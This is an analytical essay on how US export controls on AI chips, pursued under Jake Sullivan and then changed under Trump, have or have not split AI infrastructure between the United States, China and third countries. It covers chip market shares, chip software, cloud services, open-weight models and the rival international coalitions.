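Sullivan wanted some cooperation on AI to continue. In an interview in his last days in office, he urged Trump to work with China's leader, Xi Jinping, toward worldwide rules for AI comparable to those for nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). But rivals could agree on such rules while running their AI on entirely different hardware.

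### After leaving office

Sullivan has since been franker about what he wanted for other countries. In the summer of 2025, he told Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he wanted "the world running on American AI, not Chinese AI", and on American chips too (*Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*). He supported selling chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates if they met high security standards, but only up to a limit, because he did not want the United States to depend on the Gulf for computing power as it once had for oil.

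Someone with that aim would rather have every country build on American technology than see the world divided between two stacks, because each country that builds on Chinese technology is a lost customer.

Labenz argued that the case for the controls had kept shifting, from denying China advanced military applications, to stopping it from building the strongest models, to just having many more AI systems at work than China did. He said Chinese citizens might reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to deny them the ordinary benefits of AI, such as an AI doctor. Sullivan denied wanting that and did not think the controls would have that effect. He said the purpose had always been a national security advantage, though large language models had changed officials' view of which technologies to restrict. He also saw no practical way to sell chips to China for civilian use alone, given its policy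 of military-civil fusion.

In January 2026 Sullivan described another advantage of the controls. He said in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* that China had struggled to build data centres abroad because it could not make enough chips. Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, and Sullivan feared that Alibaba and Tencent would use it to serve Chinese models to the rest of the world. He was speaking more than three years after the first rule, so officials may have come to value this benefit only after imposing the controls.

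In the same interview Sullivan admitted that when officials ran exercises on the AI race with China, they "did not factor in the possibility" that Washington would loosen its own controls. They evidently saw the controls as lasting policy, not as something to trade away in negotiations. The longer a ban is likely to last, the more sense it makes for Chinese companies to pay for a replacement.

The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) asked Sullivan how a small yard was compatible with the largest possible lead. He answered that the yard was small because the controls covered few products, and China could still buy many kinds of chips for games, electronics and other commercial uses. The goal of a large lead, he said, applied only to the controlled products, where officials no longer wanted to sell China chips just one generation behind. He said this was "not a broad-based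 technology denial regime".

The explanation is consistent, but controls that are "small" because they cover only a few products can still hold back a whole industry if every company in it needs those products.

Sullivan told Schneider in *Jake Sullivan*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, that officials had considered the risk of Chinese retaliation before imposing the controls, and had kept them narrow partly to avoid a massive reaction. Officials also expected China to try to replace what it lost. The Wire China reports that they wanted to act while China's ability to make its own chips was still constrained. Sullivan told The Verge that Chinese leaders had declared years before the controls that they intended to end their dependence on American chips.

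Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the Framework, described Washington's dilemma over third countries to The Wire China. The more American technology Washington allows abroad, the more of it is likely to reach China, but tighter restrictions create more openings for Chinese suppliers. Horowitz said this after leaving government, but Sullivan's warning about China's ecosystem shows that officials had the second danger in mind before they issued the rule.

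### The case for intent

The growing scope of the controls is good evidence that officials wanted more than to keep a few chips out of weapons. The controls first covered advanced chips and factories, and by the end they covered computing power worldwide and model weights. Three weeks after the first rule, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said the agency would look beyond semiconductors to other areas that China was using to threaten the United States and its allies, according to JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*.

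Officials say they were mostly closing gaps in the controls. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, told The Wire China that drawing the line was "a fraught process" and that they kept having to redraw it as new information came in. That explanation fits the 2023 rule well, since the rule dealt with the A800, the H800 and purchases through foreign branches. But officials also had a choice about how far to go. The Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, and the White House and the other agencies involved refused.

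Besides closing gaps, the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment were meant to stop China from making for itself what it could no longer buy. They show a determination to hold China back, but they are also evidence against a split as the goal, because officials who wanted two separate stacks would have had little reason to try so hard to stop China from building its own.

Early commentators saw a change of purpose. CSPC's *Friday News Roundup* (2022), from the Center for the Study of the Presidency and Congress, read Sullivan's September speech as a move from seeking a relative lead to seeking an absolute one. It cited an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies on how the October rule targeted the chokepoints in China's AI efforts. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* traced the lack of clarity about national security to a 2018 law,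 in which Congress told agencies to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies without saying what national security meant beyond its traditional scope. In its account, Sullivan was the first to say clearly what it meant.

In *“As Large of a Lead as Possible”?*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) argue that the "large lead" slogan describes Biden's technology policy better than the "small yard". Officials sought the greatest possible advantage in technologies with no clear line between civilian and military use, and also wanted jobs at home and leverage in economic disputes. Klumpp and Hensing consider a far-reaching division of the world's technology increasingly likely, but they present it as a consequence of pursuing the lead. Their judgement also covers biotechnology, clean energy and industrial subsidies.

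Chinese officials call the controls containment and say the US uses them for economic leverage. Matt Axelrod, the Biden administration's head of export enforcement, said the administration consistently denied the charge about economic leverage. But Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military justification was "a nice lie" and that the controls were really about economic competition.

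Sullivan's account supports some of this. He told The Cognitive Revolution that leading in AI would help a country develop "coercive economic statecraft tools", and he wanted the United States to have them first. His denial of any wish to contain China is therefore hard to accept on advanced AI. But Washington could hold back China's AI industry without asking other countries to choose a side, and it did not use the chip rules to ask them to until January 2025.

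The Framework required validated operators to end their dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment. Officials presented such conditions as security measures that would let American technology spread safely. Security is a good explanation for the required guards and audits, and for the ban on Chinese networking equipment, which could give an intruder a way in. It is a less convincing explanation for the condition on AI processors. Having Huawei processors in a data centre does not make it easier to smuggle Nvidia chips into China, although servicing them might bring Huawei's engineers on to the site. The condition makes more sense if officials also wanted to deny Chinese chipmakers their best potential customers abroad.

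### Different aims for China and for third countries

Officials accepted a split with China as a consequence of the controls. They deliberately denied China the best chips and the means to make them, knowing that its leaders already wanted to be self-sufficient. They expected the United States to gain enough of a lead to justify giving China another reason to build its own stack. The controls fell far short of complete separation, because China could still buy most ordinary chips, rent advanced ones abroad and download American open-weight models.

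Officials did seek a split in third countries, but only in part of the stack. They wanted the largest data centres outside China to run without advanced Chinese hardware, and they used access to American chips as leverage. Smaller buyers could still have used both countries' chips, and the Framework did not stop data centres from hosting Chinese models. Officials hoped to keep nearly all of the world on American technology, and accepted the risk that some countries, faced with ceilings and conditions, would buy from Huawei instead.

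## Have the controls divided AI infrastructure?

In 2025, critics and defenders of the controls forecast different outcomes. By late 2026, there was enough evidence to test parts of both forecasts.

### Two forecasts

Critics said denying chips to China would build up China's chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, often complained that the controls forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

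Critics also expected the Framework's ceilings to send other countries to Chinese suppliers. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, warned in January 2025 that the rule would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued the next month that Tier 2 countries would turn to China, as many had for 5G equipment. Both companies stood to lose sales. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the Framework restricted sales to some EU members, but they were complaining about access, not predicting a shift to Chinese suppliers.

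The defenders' case depended on a shortage of Chinese chips. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, described faster Chinese self-reliance as "an implicitly accepted cost" of US policy. In theory, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have more orders at home than it could fill. Huawei would then have few chips to export, and US suppliers could set their terms in other countries without serious competition. Rhodium doubted parts of this theory because Dutch and Japanese firms were still servicing machines in Chinese factories, and Huawei had had about six months to stockpile high-bandwidth memory between the first press reports of a ban and the ban itself.

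The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which the think tank considered very aggressive assumptions, Huawei's output would equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in the first year and 2 per cent in the second.

Both sides could be right about chips, because China's industry could grow large enough to take over its home market and still be too small to supply other countries.

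### Chips

In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 per cent, while Huawei's reached 28 per cent and four other Chinese makers together had 19 per cent. These figures are from the market research firm IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026).

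Some accounts put Chinese makers further ahead. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that they had passed half of the market. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026) on the Russian site ServerNews, though IDC's count for the first half of the year does not support this.

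Counting chips overstates China's progress because it counts weak and strong processors equally. In a defence of the controls published by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He says Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The size of Nvidia's remaining lead is also unclear from IDC's figures because, as 凤凰网 points out, IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34 per cent.

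Chinese developers have replaced American chips faster for running models than for training them. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But DeepSeek and its rivals still train their models largely on Nvidia hardware. That reliance seems inconsistent with The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, which credits the controls with creating a parallel ecosystem "totally independent of Western influence".

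Chinese chipmakers also depend on foreign equipment. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Rhodium study of each layer of the stack, reports that foreign suppliers hold about three-quarters of China's market for chipmaking tools. But their position is weakening. Since mid-2024, the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China, excluding chip-printing machines, have shrunk by about 3 per cent a year, while those of the top five Chinese firms have grown by 36 per cent.

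Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could produce the processor parts for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if factory yields stay poor and Huawei's AI chips get a quarter of the advanced production lines. If Huawei's AI chips get half of the advanced lines and yields reach 50 per cent, the estimate rises above six million, which is 50 per cent more than the Council on Foreign Relations' aggressive assumption. Nvidia shipped about six million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and its output is growing.

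Each finished Ascend chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the December 2024 rule cut off. The Chinese memory maker CXMT aimed to begin mass production of a suitable type in 2026 but had not yet shown that it could. The Straits Times reports that Huawei has since raised the price of one Ascend model by 60 per cent, citing tight component supplies.

The defenders' forecast about exports has held up so far. Huawei tried to sell small numbers of Ascend chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Goujon and colleagues say those efforts "fizzled under the threat of US backlash". Washington had declared that Huawei's chips violated US export controls, and it included in trade deals commitments to align with those controls. Buyers may therefore have feared losing access to American hardware, or they may have preferred it, as defenders predicted.

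Malaysia could become the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI processors over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. In September 2026 its government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a $494 million project to keep sensitive national data under domestic control, Deccan Chronicle reports in *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). It had not announced a supplier by 8 September, when Wang (2026) wrote about the plan in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*.

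On 30 November 2026, Huawei also began offering foreign customers a cloud computing service based on its Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

### Chip software

Incompatibility is most direct in the software between a model and its processor. Nvidia's version is called CUDA, and Huawei's is called CANN. In *The Great Divide*, a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) analysis, Lang, Duranton and colleagues (2026) say most AI code in commercial use would need rewriting to move from one to the other. They don't estimate the cost, which matters because a large laboratory can assign engineers to the job, but a hospital or bank with only a few specialists may stay with whatever its existing programs support.

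DeepSeek has shown that a developer can use both American and Chinese chips. It trained its V4 model, released in April 2026, at least partly on Nvidia chips and optimised it to run on Huawei's. Lang and colleagues still expect developers in each country to increasingly tune their models for that country's hardware, which would make switching more expensive even where no law prevents it.

### Cloud

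In China and the United States, domestic companies dominate the cloud market and foreign providers have a negligible share. Elsewhere, US companies are far ahead of Chinese ones. Goujon and colleagues estimate that US companies spent about five times as much as Chinese companies on data-centre infrastructure in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. They find that Chinese providers have been "almost completely sidelined" in the global AI cloud market. Defenders of the controls expected this, though it also means that third countries have so far had little chance to form a separate Chinese-led system.

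The two stacks also remain connected through the cloud. Chinese developers have rented American chips in foreign data centres, many in South-East Asia. A laboratory in Hangzhou can use CUDA to train a model on Nvidia processors in Malaysia, then run the finished model on Huawei's chips at home.

The November 2026 rule on remote access could cut much of this link, but existing arrangements have until February 2027 to comply, so its effect isn't yet visible. On 23 November the Commerce Department also added seven South-East Asian organisations to the Entity List. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026.

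### Models

Chinese models have spread abroad much further than Chinese chips. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, Chinese developers accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in 2025 and American developers for 31 per cent, according to Goujon and colleagues. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 1.4 billion downloads. The figures cover only downloads within a year of a model's release, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the model.

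Some companies, however, have used Chinese models for serious work. The US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase almost halved its internal spending on AI, partly by making Chinese open-weight models the default for its engineers. In 2026, Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own systems to contain a cyberattack, after safety restrictions on commercial models blocked its requests.

An open-weight model from Beijing can run on Nvidia processors in Ohio or Nairobi, so a country can adopt Chinese models without adopting anything else from China, and the controls never prevented this. A commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, therefore predicts that hardware will divide while models continue to cross borders. Governments can count chips and stop shipments, but they can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

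Closed models have divided further. Each country's leading systems are either unavailable in the other or under growing political scrutiny there. Multinationals have adapted; Lang and colleagues note that Apple uses Alibaba's models for its AI features in China and OpenAI's elsewhere.

The US government can also cut off friendly countries' access to American models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using a newly released model, and the company had to suspend it for every customer. Goujon and colleagues think this made open models more appealing, and Chinese ones were then among the strongest available.

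China could close off some of its own models too. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover the overseas deployment of restricted models but exempt technology already public through open-source releases, so it would not affect the Chinese models now in use abroad.

### Rival blocs

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. China has organised its own body, the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation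 Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Brazil and Serbia, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members.

The US then moved to make membership exclusive. In *Pax Silica*, Stanciuc (2026) described a draft letter warning 35 countries in US initiatives that they could not also join China's. Caixin Global reports that the US had assured Singapore in May that joining the Pax Silica initiative did not oblige it to choose between the US and China, but that Singapore received the letter in August. *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) notes that Kazakhstan had already joined both groups. China replied that forcing countries to choose would hold back progress and serve nobody.

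The Shanghai organisation is the clearest sign of a political division, but it is little evidence of a division in infrastructure. Its stated aims are cooperation and global governance, and a member can sign its agreement and still run its data centres on Nvidia chips. BCG thinks companies outside the United States and China can still mix the two stacks at a manageable cost, though it expects political pressure to reduce that freedom.

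### What caused the change?

China's drive to replace foreign chips is older than the Biden controls. In 2014 it adopted a national plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030 and started a $26.1 billion state investment fund, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*. Chinese designers of advanced chips, including Huawei, also began losing access to foreign factories in 2020, under Trump's first administration.

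But those plans had not displaced Nvidia by 2022. If Huang's figure is roughly right, Nvidia still had nearly the whole Chinese market eight years after the national plan. Chinese companies had little commercial reason to accept weaker processors and rewrite their software while they could buy the best. By giving them a reason, the controls probably sped up a change that Beijing already wanted.

The size of the effect is harder to judge because policy in both capitals has changed since Biden left office. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which Biden's rules had allowed, for several months. Then in January 2026 it relaxed the controls on stronger chips. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below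 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits. The main conditions are:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau can be no more than half of those to customers in the United States.
- An independent US laboratory must test the chips before export.
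- Buyers must screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

The presumption of denial still applies to Chinese companies' sites in most other countries. A Chinese firm is therefore more likely to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

By the time Washington allowed these sales, Beijing was discouraging them. Lang and colleagues report that ByteDance, Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, could not get permission to deploy the chips, and that state-funded data centres had to use domestic ones. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) says Chinese companies need approval to import even the Nvidia products that US rules permit. Chinese policy therefore caused some of Nvidia's loss of market share in 2026. The earlier controls may have persuaded Beijing that American supply was unreliable, but relaxing them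 did not restore the market.

The evidence is weaker still for third countries. BIS never enforced the Framework, so no country ran out of its allocation and no operator had to remove Huawei processors to get validated status. Microsoft and Oracle issued their warnings in response to a rule they hoped to change. Malaysia's interest in Huawei can't confirm those warnings. A report cited by Goujon and colleagues shows that a possible deal was already in the news on 20 May 2025, a week after the Trump administration abandoned the ceilings. The prospect of a quota could have contributed to Malaysia's interest, but so could other motives. Malaysia was still considering Huawei in September 2026, which suggests that a government may want Chinese hardware even when no quota limits its supply of American chips.

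### How far the gap could widen

Rhodium Group has projected how US policy from late 2026 onwards could affect the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese firms. It considers two policies. Under a transactional approach, the US government would let Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, the government would restrict that access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales.

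| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would widen the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, the gap would depend mostly on Chinese production and could be anywhere from 5 to 17 times. Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely, and that Beijing will pursue self-reliance in either case.

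These are projections about current policy and do not measure the effect of Biden's rules. A gap in computing power is also not the same as a split, since Chinese firms could have far less computing power than American ones and still depend on Nvidia. The gap in 2030 would be fivefold under strict enforcement if China's chip output grew quickly, and also under a transactional policy if it grew slowly. But under strict enforcement, Chinese developers would have lost most of their access to American chips, and much more of their work would run on Huawei's hardware and software.
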